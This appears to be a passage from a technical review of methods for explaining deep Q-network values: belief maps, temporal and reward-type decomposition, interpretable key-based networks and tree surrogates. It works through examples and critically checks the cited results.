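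There is some direct evidence that a DQN's stored experience affects what it learns. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DQNs trained on Breakout with replay buffers that held from 100 to 1,000,000 transitions. Buffer size strongly affected how much attention the agents gave to the bricks.

These effects are hard to predict from a fixed log, because an agent that learns something different will also collect different data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes the effect of removing data while the rest of the log stays the same from the effect of removing it and then letting data collection continue. The two effects are the same only when the learner doesn't affect its own data. The replays by Irfan and colleagues measure only the first effect.

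*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second question for PPO agents. In a moon-landing task, some experiences looked harmful when judged by the next round of training but helped over a longer period. When an experience is removed, the paper's method follows the effect through later updates. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the results of actual retraining on one robot task and 0.22 on another, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method. Including the change in later data hardly improved the predictions, but this test covered only two consecutive rounds of training.

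### From logged outcomes to chances of success

A person with no background in reinforcement learning may find a success rate easier to understand than a Q-value. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, compare three ways to estimate one:

- From memory, they divide the number of times an action was part of a successful episode by the number of times the agent took it.
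- By learning, they train a second table like a Q-table, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 otherwise and no discounting.
- From Q-values, they apply a formula that needs no further data.

The formula is

$$\hat P = (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1\right),$$

where $R^T$ is the reward for completing the task and $\sigma$ is the amount of randomness in the moves. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

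Cruz and colleagues trained 20 agents with tabular SARSA, which learns values for the policy the agent is following, including its exploration. A simulated robot had to cross a floor of six rooms without leaving by a wrong exit. They used the memory-based estimate as the baseline and measured the mean squared error of the other two estimates against it over training, for the three actions in the first room.

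| Estimate | Predictable moves | Moves with 10% randomness |
|---|---|---|
| By learning | 0.011 to 0.018 | 0.015 to 0.017 |
| From Q-values | 0.007 to 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.007 |
| Memory with added noise, as a control | 0.019 to 0.025 | 0.017 to 0.027 |

An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points. The formula did best, but some of this agreement is due to Cruz and colleagues having chosen its shape to fit the other two estimates.

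The formula can't generally recover a probability, because a Q-value also depends on delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that will certainly earn a reward of 1 after 22 steps has a Q-value of about 0.1, which the formula turns into a 50% chance of success. A 50% chance of an immediate reward of 1 has a Q-value of 0.5, which the formula turns into 85%.

The memory baseline has its own problem because it averages over the whole of training. If an agent fails in its first 100 episodes and succeeds in the next 200, the baseline gives the first action a success rate of 67%, even though the agent now succeeds every time.

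Cruz and colleagues also applied the formula to a robot arm that sorted six objects using deep Q-learning on camera images. They reported a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left. They had no memory baseline for this task because a table couldn't hold all the possible images, so the accuracy of these figures is unknown.

There are reasons to doubt the reported 59%. The Q-value for grabbing reached about 0.45. The formula gives 59% if this value is divided by 3, the total reward for the task, but 83% if it is divided by 1, the reward for the final object. Cruz and colleagues also describe a softmax output layer, which forces the four Q-values to add up to 1. A network that had learned nothing and rated all four actions equally would therefore output 0.25 for each, which the formula converts to 46% when dividing by 3.

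In *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (2022), Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter used the formula with DQN agents that flew a simulated drone towards a mailbox. Because some Q-values were negative and therefore had no logarithm, they first rescaled the values in each state to lie between 0 and the maximum reward. The resulting explanation might give a 97% chance of success for moving left and 88% for moving right.

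With this rescaling, the highest value seen in a state always becomes a probability of nearly 100%, so if the values range from −100 to −50, −50 counts as near-certain success. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get high probabilities even if it has failed to learn the task. They checked that the better directions scored higher, but didn't compare the percentages with how often the drone found the mailbox.

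The learned estimate is a better starting point for a DQN. A researcher could estimate how often the finished agent succeeds by running fitted Q evaluation with a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, then compare the predictions with success rates in new episodes.

### Missing actions, other policies, coarse matching and few samples

When a log contains no example of an action, the action's estimated value doesn't come from the data. In CliffWalking, a small grid task that Irfan and colleagues also tested, stepping off the cliff had a value of −109.17. After SKIP removed the falls from the log, the estimate stayed at its initial value of 0, and the agent kept walking off the cliff.

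Gottesman and colleagues' estimator likewise counts whatever follows a dead end as 0. In their hospital task, every reward was between −1 and 0, so counting missing rewards as 0 could make a treatment policy look better than it was.

Repeating the calculation from different starting values can show whether an estimate depends on actions missing from the log. Suppose the agent's policy takes a third action, z, at state B, and z never appears in the log. If the value of z starts at 0, a table-based estimate for "go" is 0, and if it starts at 10, the estimate is 9. With neural networks, the equivalent test is to train several from different random weights and see whether their estimates disagree. More computation on the same log can't remove this dependence, so the researcher has to collect examples of z or leave the affected states out of the evaluation.

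When the behaviour policy differs from the policy being evaluated, the average return and fitted Q evaluation give different values, as with 0.45 and 0.9. One remedy is to use only stretches of play in which the agent always took the greedy action, but this leaves little data. Late in standard DQN training, when about 92.5% of actions are greedy, only about one in 2,400 stretches of 100 decisions would qualify. *Importance sampling* keeps the average correct by giving such stretches more weight, but the estimate then depends on very few of them. Fitted Q evaluation can combine parts of different episodes if the log covers the actions it needs.

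Coarse state matching merges states that need different values. Suppose it merges B with another state, C, and x earns 1 at B but 0 at C. If the log contains equal numbers of each, x gets a value of 0.5, and the value of "go" falls from 0.9 to 0.45. A different behaviour policy could cause the same drop, but this one would remain even if the agent always chose x. In a game with little randomness, widely varying rewards for the same action in a merged state are a warning sign. Adding a feature or requiring a closer match can separate the states, but leaves fewer samples for each.

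With few samples, the average return is noisy, and Q-learning is also biased upwards because, like DQN's targets, it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose x and y each earn 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the true value of "go" is 0.45 whichever action follows. Q-learning on the log gives an average estimate of 0.56 with five samples of each action, and still about 0.475 with 100 of each. Resampling whole episodes and repeating the calculation shows how noisy an estimate is. A researcher can remove the bias in this example as Double Q-learning does, by using one half of the log to choose the action and the other half to value it.

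## Splitting a Q-value by future state, time and reward type

Even a perfectly accurate Q-value is one number, and many different futures can produce it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up or down. The upper route ends at a treasure chest worth 4 points, and the lower route passes four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted rewards are:

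| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes yield 4 points, and the drone goes down only because it reaches the coins sooner. We couldn't infer this from the Q-values 3.26 and 3.52 alone, because they would also fit a lower route with slightly more points or an upper route on which the drone sometimes fails to reach the chest.

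Written out in full, a Q-value is a sum over everything that might follow the action:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\ \sum_{s',a'} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s', a_t = a' \mid s, a, \pi)\; r(s',a').$$

Each term in the sum that makes up a Q-value is the probability of being in a certain state and taking a certain action at time $t$, multiplied by the discounted reward for that state and action. Grouping the terms by state shows which states the expected reward comes from, and grouping them by time shows when it is expected. If the reward has several sources, such as coins and crashes, a researcher can also group the terms by source.

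### Belief maps

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) groups the terms by future state. Alongside each Q-value, the agent learns a table called a belief map, $H(s,a)$. Each entry is the expected number of times the agent will later take a particular action in a particular state, with later visits discounted.

The agent updates the map whenever it updates the Q-value. If $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state $s'$, the update is

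$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left(1_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $1_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. This is the Q-learning update with a visit in place of the reward.

Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the results, gives back the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\; R(s',a').$$

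For the drone's lower route, the map contains 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for the five moves. The rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the weighted sum is 3.52.

Yau and colleagues prove that this equation holds after every update if the map and the Q-table both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. Both sides are zero at the start. If the equation holds before an update, multiplying the new map by the rewards gives $(1-\alpha)Q(s,a) + \alpha(r + \gamma Q(s',a^*))$, which is the new Q-value.

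The equation holds even when the Q-value is wrong. In the earlier example, "go" leads from state A to state B, where action x earns 1 and ends the episode. After two episodes of "go" followed by x, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, the Q-value of "go" is 0.225. The map for "go" then contains 0.75 for "go" itself and 0.225 for x. Only x earns a reward, so the map also gives 0.225, although the correct value is 0.9. An exact match therefore shows which expected visits make up the Q-value, but not whether the agent will make those visits.

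### Why the map cannot be recovered from Q-values

A researcher can't work out the map from the finished Q-values alone. Yau and colleagues state this as a theorem for tasks with more than one optimal policy. In their example, two actions lead from the start to different states. In each of these states, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1, with no discounting. Both routes are worth 2, so the value of the starting state doesn't show which one the agent will take.

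The difficulty also arises without ties. The equation that links a map to its Q-value has one known total and an unknown entry for every state and action. In the Taxi task that Yau and colleagues use, which has 500 states and 6 actions, each Q-value has 3,000 unknowns. Visits to states without reward add nothing to the sum, so a Q-value contains no information about them.

Yau and colleagues conclude that no general method can produce such explanations after training, but that is too strong if the researcher has anything besides the Q-values. A researcher can run the finished agent in a simulator and count the states it visits, or use recorded transitions to learn a new map for the finished policy. Either approach can show what the agent will do next, but not which expected visits went into its Q-values during training. Those expected visits can differ from what the agent will do if the training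 data were unrepresentative.

### Belief maps in Blackjack, Cartpole and Taxi

The difference matters in a Blackjack example where Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed replay buffer. The player had 7 and the dealer showed 5. The poorly trained agent's belief map gave too high a chance of going bust after taking a card, which explains why that agent stopped taking cards too early. Simulating the game would have given the true chances, which would not have revealed the reason for the mistake.

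In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Yau and colleagues sorted the continuous positions and speeds into 162 states. The belief maps didn't match the path the agent took in simulation. They attribute this mismatch to the coarse states, because the agent can't distinguish between starts in the same state. Its map therefore covers many possible paths, even though the simulation repeats exactly from the same start.

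The Taxi agent has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. At first, its map covered several routes, including the trips to and from the passenger, but the map narrowed to the shortest path as the taxi got closer to the goal. In one state, the maps for the two best actions showed two different, equally good routes. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

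The theorem covers Q-tables. For a DQN, Yau and colleagues train a second network to output the map, using the DQN's greedy action in its targets. Both networks start with random weights, so the equation fails before the first update. Starting both outputs at zero wouldn't be enough, because a gradient step on one state also changes the outputs for other states, and the two networks won't change by matching amounts.

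Yau and colleagues tested these networks on Cartpole and Taxi. They confirmed numerically that the equation held in their implementation, but for the DQNs they relied mainly on whether the maps looked sensible. Checking the sum would be a weak test in some of these tasks. In Cartpole, the agent earns 1 for every step, so without discounting, any map with the right total number of visits gives the right Q-value, even if the visits are to the wrong states. In Blackjack, only the final outcomes earn a reward, so the hands in between don't affect the sum.

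The other obstacle is the size of the second network. For Cartpole, it has about 4 million weights, roughly 60 times as many as the DQN it is used to explain, because it needs an output for every state and action. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for this approach. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting visits to a few concepts that people recognise, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of visits to every state.

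### Splitting by time

Temporal Reward Decomposition, the method of Towers and colleagues, scales to Atari because the number of outputs depends on how many time steps it covers, not on the number of states. For each action, the network predicts each of the next $N$ discounted rewards separately and uses one final output for all later rewards combined. With $N = 40$, a Breakout agent has 41 outputs for each of its four actions, or 164 instead of 4. The agent adds each action's 41 outputs to get its Q-value and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

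The training targets are shifted by one time step. A reward that is five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move, so the prediction for five steps ahead should equal the discount factor times the next state's prediction for four steps ahead. The target for the first output is the reward the agent received. The target for the last output combines the next state's last two outputs.

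Consider the earlier update in which the agent earned 1 and the best action in the next state had a value of 5.4. Suppose that $N = 3$ and that this 5.4 consists of 0, 0.9, 0.1 and a remainder of 4.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the targets are:

| Output | Calculation | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Reward now | Observed | 1 |
| Reward after 1 step | 0.99 × 0 | 0 |
| Reward after 2 steps | 0.99 × 0.9 | 0.891 |
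| Everything later | 0.99 × (0.1 + 4.4) | 4.455 |

They add up to 6.346, the ordinary DQN target. Towers and colleagues tried training on this total alone, but the separate outputs didn't converge to the right rewards. This is expected, since any split with the right total would have had zero error.

The remainder is the only output whose target contains an earlier version of itself. So if the Q-values grow far too high, as DQN's did in Asterix, most of the growth should appear in the remainder.

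### Retraining an existing agent

Towers and colleagues started from published DQNs for three Atari games. A DQN doesn't have the extra outputs, so they used a procedure called QDagger to train a new network with the old agent as its teacher. The new network trained for a million steps on the teacher's replay buffer and then for four million steps on its own play, with an added penalty for departing from the teacher's choices. The extra outputs and the teacher together slowed training by about 10%.

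The scores below are from one training run per game, with 25 rewards predicted separately.

| Game | Original DQN | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Chance or the additional training could explain the gains of 3% to 13%, but splitting the Q-value clearly didn't ruin the agent's performance. Predicting more rewards separately didn't make the agent perform worse either, which surprised Towers and colleagues.

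The separate outputs come from the retrained agent, so they describe the original DQN only to the extent that the two agents agree. Towers and colleagues checked this by plotting the mean squared difference between the two agents' Q-values during training. The retrained agent's Q-values came close to the original's but didn't match them exactly.

Even a small remaining difference can reverse the choice between nearly tied actions. A mean squared difference of 0.01, for instance, corresponds to a typical gap of 0.1. It would help to know how often the two agents choose the same action on the same screen. Agreement with the original also does not show that the retrained agent is accurate, because it may have learned the original's mistakes.

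### Reading the predicted rewards

For a Space Invaders screen, the retrained agent predicted a reward every 8 to 9 steps, or a little over half a second of play. The first two peaks in predicted reward, 6 and 15 steps ahead, were sharp. The third spanned two steps and the fourth about ten. In Breakout, the predicted rewards came about 15 steps apart. Both patterns fit the games, because the agent has to wait between hits.

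Towers and colleagues read the height of each peak as the agent's confidence that it will receive a reward at that step. An expected reward equals the probability of a reward only if the reward is always 0 or 1. Reward clipping ensures this in Breakout and Space Invaders, where the agent never loses points. In Pong, an expected reward of 0 could mean that neither side will score, or that the agent is equally likely to win or lose a point. Even in Breakout and Space Invaders, the height is the network's estimate of the probability and may be wrong.

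The separate probabilities also don't show how the rewards are related. If the agent predicts a reward with probability 0.5 at step 23 and 0.5 at step 24, it may be about to hit one alien at one of those steps, or it may have an even chance of hitting two aliens in a row or none. The probabilities add up to 1 in both cases.

Forty steps are less than three seconds of Atari play. If rewards arrive at a steady rate and the discount factor is 0.99, these steps account for only $1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$ of the Q-value, and the other two thirds are combined into one unexplained number. Covering 90% would take about 230 steps. Towers and colleagues also offer a version in which each output covers several steps, so 40 outputs of six steps each would be enough. This version covers a longer period but is less precise about when each reward arrives.

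The method is most informative when it compares two actions. In a Seaquest example, firing immediately brought a reward sooner than waiting did, and the predictions for the two actions were almost the same afterwards, so waiting would only have delayed the shot. A one-step delay changes the value of a reward very little. For example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.951 after five steps and 0.941 after six. A gap of 0.01 between two Q-values can therefore mean that one action collects the same reward one step later, or that it is one percentage point more likely to lose a reward of about 1. The predicted rewards can be used to distinguish these cases.

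Towers and colleagues also made separate saliency maps for near and distant rewards in Breakout. The ball mattered most for the next reward, and the bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away. A saliency map of the whole Q-value would have combined both effects.

### Splitting by type of reward

A driving agent might swerve to reach its goal sooner or to avoid a crash, and knowing when it expects a reward doesn't show which. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) give the agent a separate reward for each type of event and train a separate Q-value $Q_c$ for each type $c$. The agent chooses the action whose Q-values have the highest sum.

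The training targets have to use the same next action for every type. Their method first finds the action $a^+$ with the highest total in the next state, then trains each part towards

$$y_c = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+).$$

An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), lets each part use its own best action instead. Suppose a move leads to a fork where the left path earns 10 in gold, the right path earns 15 in treasure, and taking either path ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the move is worth 14.85, all of it from treasure. HRA gives it 14.85 for treasure and 9.90 for gold, although the agent can't collect both.

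Juozapaitis and colleagues found this error in CliffWorld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster. An HRA agent standing directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall. Its gold part still predicted reward from a later trip to the gold, and its treasure part did the same for the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so the agent could no longer have collected the gold.

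They also tested a version that learns the value of the exploring policy. This can be misleading too, because the parts then include rewards and penalties from random moves that the finished agent won't make.

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, with their method, each part converges to its correct value under optimal play. The proof assumes the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. Early in training, the action with the highest total value can keep changing, which changes the targets for every part. Once the totals are accurate enough, the choice of action settles and the parts can converge.

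To explain a choice, the method subtracts the parts for one action from the parts for another. Suppose a spacecraft prefers firing its engine to drifting, with these invented differences:

| Type of reward | Advantage of firing |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a crash | +3.0 |
| Landing safely | +2.0 |
| Staying upright | +0.5 |
| Saving fuel | −4.0 |

Firing is better by 1.5 overall. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such a list to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Avoiding a crash doesn't outweigh the fuel penalty by itself, but avoiding a crash and landing safely together do, so the shortened explanation leaves out staying upright. It also lists the fuel penalty, because that penalty is why both advantages are needed.

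The parts are learned with the agent, and the agent acts on their sum, so there is no separate original Q-value to compare the sum with. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead tested the parts themselves in CliffWorld, which is small enough to compute each part's exact value for the agent's current policy. The parts learned by their method were almost exactly right by the end, while HRA's were far off. This is a strong check, but only of a network equivalent to a table, with one input per grid square and no hidden layers. In the harder Lunar Lander task, the network had a hidden layer. Their agent learned to land safely there while HRA's play kept getting worse, but good landings don't show that the parts were accurate.

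*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) splits the Q-value by reward type in Double DQN agents for Ms Pacman and a driving task. In the Ms Pacman network, the reward types share convolutional layers, followed by separate layers for normal pills, power pills, blue ghosts and dying. In the driving task, splitting the reward didn't noticeably change the agent's average score.

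However, they trained each part separately, as in HRA. The parts add up to the number the agent acts on, so they correctly show how much each one contributes to the choice, but they don't predict what this agent will collect. The blue-ghost part is trained to predict the reward of a Pacman that always does what is best for eating ghosts, even if the real one usually goes for pills. People in their user studies identified the agents' priorities more accurately with these parts than without them, which is possible even if the predictions are wrong.

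### Adding time to reward types

A split by reward type shows that an action risks a crash but not when the crash might happen. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict both what might happen and when. Their method takes a finished policy and learns the probability of each type of event at each future step. Multiplying each probability by the event's reward gives the expected reward by type and time.

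The method learns totals over fixed periods. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times an event happens in the next $h$ steps, with $Q_0 = 0$. The target for each period uses the period one step shorter:

$$y_h = e + \gamma\, Q_{h-1}(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $e$ is 1 if the event happened in the recorded step and 0 otherwise. Subtracting neighbouring totals then isolates a single step. Without discounting, if a taxi is expected to make 0.1 pickups in the next four steps and 0.8 in the next five, the chance of a pickup at the fifth step is 70%.

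The shifted targets of Temporal Reward Decomposition can be used to learn the individual steps directly from data collected by a different policy, one recorded transition at a time. Ruggeri and colleagues say this can't be done, and give that as their reason for learning totals. The actual advantage of their method is that it leaves the original agent unchanged, so there is no need to check whether a retrained copy still behaves the same way.

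They tested it on a taxi that can run out of fuel. Each attempt to move uses one unit of fuel, and traffic blocks one move in ten. The agent learned with a Q-table, not a DQN. With 10 units, it was likely to pick up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and drop them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it usually refuelled first, and the drop-off came more than ten steps later. A single Q-value for each state would have shown that having less fuel was worse, but not that it changed the agent's plan.

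In another state, the taxi preferred going south to going east. Going south led to a quick pickup but carried about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6, while going east led to the petrol station first. According to the forecasts, the overall risk of running out was similar on both routes, and the eastern route was longer. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest using such findings to adjust the rewards, for example by raising the penalty for running out of fuel.

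The taxi task is small enough to compute the true probabilities, so they could test the predictions directly. For every type of event, the mean squared error was below 0.0006, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points or less. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable for all actions. But the largest errors were much bigger:

| Actions | Largest error, by type of event |
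|---|---|
| Chosen by the policy | 12 to 28 percentage points |
| Not chosen by the policy | 21 to 78 percentage points |

Most event probabilities at most steps are probably close to zero and easy to predict, which would keep the average error low. Explanations of why an agent rejected an action depend on the second row, where the worst errors are largest.

This test compares the parts with the true future but doesn't check whether they add up to the agent's Q-value. Their sum also leaves out all rewards after the last predicted step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the missing part can be as large as $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ after $H$ steps, which is about 67 for a discount factor of 0.99 and 40 steps. Getting this bound below 1 would take 459 steps. Temporal Reward Decomposition avoids this gap by including the remainder as an output.

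### Simulating the parts

A researcher with a simulator can get this split without learning it, by running the agent forward and recording each reward by step and type. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates this with the language model GPT-4.1, which rewrites the reward code to return each type of reward separately. The system then simulates what follows an action and splits the discounted return by type and step. The expected values of these amounts, summed over all types and steps, equal the action's true value under the agent's policy.

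Kim and colleagues applied it to an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. The agent first corrected the level in one of the two lower tanks and later corrected both. It uses Soft Actor-Critic, and Kim and colleagues leave value-based networks such as DQN to future work. Their main reported accuracy, over 96%, is for recognising which kind of explanation a user wants, so it doesn't measure whether the Q-value has been split correctly.

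A generated reward function is easy to test, because its parts have to add up to the original reward at every step. This test doesn't check whether the simulated total matches the agent's Q-value. For a DQN, checking that means comparing Q-values with returns, as described earlier, and a gap would reveal an error in the network. For Soft Actor-Critic, the two can differ even if both are correct, because its Q-values normally include a bonus for varied actions.

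SPOT, Gozlan and Goldman's lookahead method, simulates a branching tree of futures instead of a single one. In their test, a PPO agent controls the traffic lights at a crossroads. SPOT samples 100 actions at each point in the tree, simulates three decisions (15 seconds) ahead, and records the reward and the critic's value along the way.

Gozlan and Goldman blocked a lane beyond the range of the agent's sensors, so its observations looked normal. At one decision during the blockage, the tree showed that a different light would reduce waiting times, and SPOT advised the operator to intervene. At a later decision, SPOT supported the agent's choice. Gozlan and Goldman don't report whether following this advice would reduce waiting over a whole episode. The simulated future could differ from the agent's own forecast because the simulation included the blocked lane, which the agent couldn't observe.

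SPOT displays values along each branch but doesn't add them up and compare them with an original Q-value. For a DQN, a researcher could add the three rewards on a branch to the discounted Q-value at its end:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 \max_{a} Q(s_3, a).$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the last term still keeps 97% of its value, so most of the sum would usually come from the network being tested. As with the Bellman error, an overestimate of 10 in every state would produce a gap of only about 0.3. The branch would also have to follow greedy actions, whereas SPOT samples actions from a softmax of the Q-values.

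### Right sums with wrong parts

A Q-value can be correct even when its parts have large errors. Suppose an action's true value is made up of 11 from a likely landing and −6 from a possible crash, and the network predicts 7 and −2. Both totals are 5, so the Q-value is right, but an explanation based on the parts would understate the expected loss from crashing by two thirds.

A researcher can test the parts of a Q-value from saved states, in the same way as the values of rejected actions, but must also record each reward's step and type. Rare events need many runs. For example, it takes about 475 runs to measure a 5% chance of crashing with a standard error of one percentage point.

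Checking the next 40 predicted rewards takes 40 steps of play per run, while checking a whole Q-value against the full return takes several hundred at a discount factor of 0.99. The shorter check can also help locate an error. If the first 40 predictions match the observed rewards but the agent's Q-value is well above its full return, the error is in the part of the Q-value that covers later steps.

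## Replacing the Q-network with a model people can read

Splitting a Q-value shows what reward the network predicts, but not how it computes that prediction from a screen. Some researchers have tried to make this computation readable, either by redesigning the network or by training a simpler model to imitate it.

### Learned keys with fixed values

*Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2019) introduces an interpretable DQN, or i-DQN. It uses DQN's convolutional design to turn the recent frames into 256 numbers. In place of DQN's output layer, it compares these numbers with a small set of learned reference points called *keys*.

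Each action has 20 keys, and each key has a value. Before training, the program draws 20 values at random, usually between −25 and 25, and uses the same 20 for every action. Training moves the keys but never changes their values, so a key for "right" with a value of 25 should end up close to the states where the agent expects a return of about 25 from moving right.

The network computes a Q-value in two steps:

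$$w_i^a(s) = \frac{e^{h(s)\cdot h_i^a}}{\sum_j e^{h(s)\cdot h_j^a}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i^a(s)\, v_i.$$

Here $h(s)$ is the list of 256 numbers for the state, $h_i^a$ is the $i$th key for action $a$, and $v_i$ is that key's value. The product $h(s)\cdot h_i^a$ measures how similar the state is to the key. The weights $w_i^a$, called *attention*, are positive and add up to 1, so the Q-value is a weighted average of the fixed values.

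Suppose an action has only three keys, with values of −5, 10 and 25, and the state's similarities to them are 0, 1 and 2. The attention weights are then about 9%, 24% and 67%, and the Q-value is 18.6.

The weights contain more information than the Q-value. Putting all the attention on 10 gives a Q-value of 10, and so does splitting it equally between −5 and 25. Training pushes the weights towards the probabilities of different returns, so the second pattern would describe a gamble. The agent also explores by favouring actions with a wide spread, which it measures by the standard deviation $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i v_i^2 - Q^2}$. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would mean taking the square root of a negative number.)

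Fixed values also prevent an i-DQN with this range from outputting a Q-value above 25. Its estimates can't grow without limit as DQN's did in Asterix, but it can't represent true values above 25 either.

To show what a key stands for, Annasamy and Sycara train a decoder, a network that redraws the screen from the 256 numbers that encode it. They then give the decoder a key in place of those numbers. The resulting image should show what the agent's network associates with a particular action and value, regardless of the current screen.

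### Game scores and memorised play

Annasamy and Sycara trained the i-DQN on eight Atari games and compared it with their own Double DQN and with published scores. Results for five of the games are below.

| Game | Double DQN, 10 million frames | i-DQN, 10 million frames | Double DQN, 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman | 2,251 | 6,132 | 2,711 |
| Qbert | 10,227 | 19,138 | 15,089 |
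| Venture | 71 | 985 | 98 |
| Alien | 1,533 | 2,381 | 3,748 |
| Space Invaders | 563 | 979 | 2,526 |

After 10 million frames, the i-DQN scored higher than the Double DQN trained for comparison in all eight games. In five, it also beat the published score for 200 million frames. The keys may not explain the higher scores, because the two agents also explored differently. Training the i-DQN took about twice as long. Still, the scores show that an agent with this more readable design can play competitively.

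The images were less successful. In Ms Pacman, the images for keys with a value of 25 contained yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suggest that these are positions of Pacman that the network has memorised. To test the images, they replaced the similarity between a state and a key with the similarity between the current screen and the key's image, and measured how often this led to the action the agent took.

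The best agreement was 30.8%, using colour screens. With shrunken grey screens, it was at most 19.9%. Annasamy and Sycara compare these figures with 11%, the agreement expected from choosing randomly among nine actions. That baseline is too low. Three actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's moves, so always guessing the most common one would have matched more than 21% of the time.

The images therefore explain few of the agent's choices, but the low agreement doesn't rule out memorisation. The decoder never saw a key during training, so it may have drawn the keys badly. Comparing whole screens also gives the maze a lot of weight, and the maze looks much the same wherever Pacman is. Annasamy and Sycara got clearer images by giving the redrawing task ten times more weight in training, but this cut the Ms Pacman score from 6,132 to 3,245.

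Edited game states gave better evidence of memorisation. In Ms Pacman, Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet right beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its usual moves, and its attention weights showed high confidence. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangle of ships by shooting from the left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent used the same strategy and failed.

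These few handmade cases show that the agent can overfit to training trajectories, but not how often it does. Running the same test on an ordinary DQN would show whether the keys are part of the problem. The replay buffer may also have contributed, since it held 10,000 transitions instead of DQN's usual million.

### Trees fitted to Q-values

In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) fit a readable substitute model to a trained DQN's Q-values to explain the network without redesigning it.

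A tree sorts states by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cart is moving faster than a certain speed. The last question leads to a *leaf*. An ordinary regression tree predicts the same value for every state in a leaf, but a linear model U-tree (LMUT) gives each leaf its own formula:

$$Q(s,a) \approx w_0 + \sum_j w_j f_j,$$

where $f_j$ are the features of the state and $w_j$ are their weights. There is a separate tree for each action. In the pole-balancing task, for example, one leaf for "push left" might have the formula $40 - 30 \times \text{angle}$. A reader could see that, within this leaf, each extra 0.1 of angle lowers the predicted return by 3.

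The training states can be those recorded during the DQN's own training, with the finished network supplying the Q-values. If nobody kept those records, the finished network can play new games, making random moves less often over time. The LMUT adjusts the formula in each leaf by gradient descent. When this no longer reduces the error enough, it searches for a question that splits the leaf into groups whose Q-values vary less.

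Liu and colleagues tested LMUTs on Mountain Car, Cart Pole and the mobile game Flappy Bird against five other tree methods. They write in their abstract that LMUTs imitate Q-functions substantially better than the alternatives, but their detailed results are more mixed. LMUTs fitted better than the other methods that learn from a stream of data, and with much smaller trees. M5, an older method that trains on the whole dataset at once, fitted better than LMUTs in Mountain Car and Flappy Bird, while LMUTs fitted best in Cart Pole. LMUTs came closest to the DQN's game performance.

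Some LMUTs are hard to read. Flappy Bird has 6,400 pixel features, so a leaf's formula can have 6,400 weights. Liu and colleagues instead highlight the most influential parts of the image.

### A close fit that earns nothing

Small errors in a tree's Q-values can matter a great deal when two actions nearly tie. Suppose an agent can *collect* a reward of 5, which ends the episode, or *wait*, which earns nothing and leaves everything unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.99, collecting is worth 5 and waiting once is worth $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$. Suppose also that the DQN has learned both values correctly, and that two trees imitate it:

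| Model | Collect | Wait | Average error in Q-values | Action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5.00 | 4.95 | – | Collect | 5 |
| Close tree | 4.97 | 4.98 | 0.03 | Wait | 0 |
| Poor tree | 8.00 | 7.00 | 2.53 | Collect | 5 |

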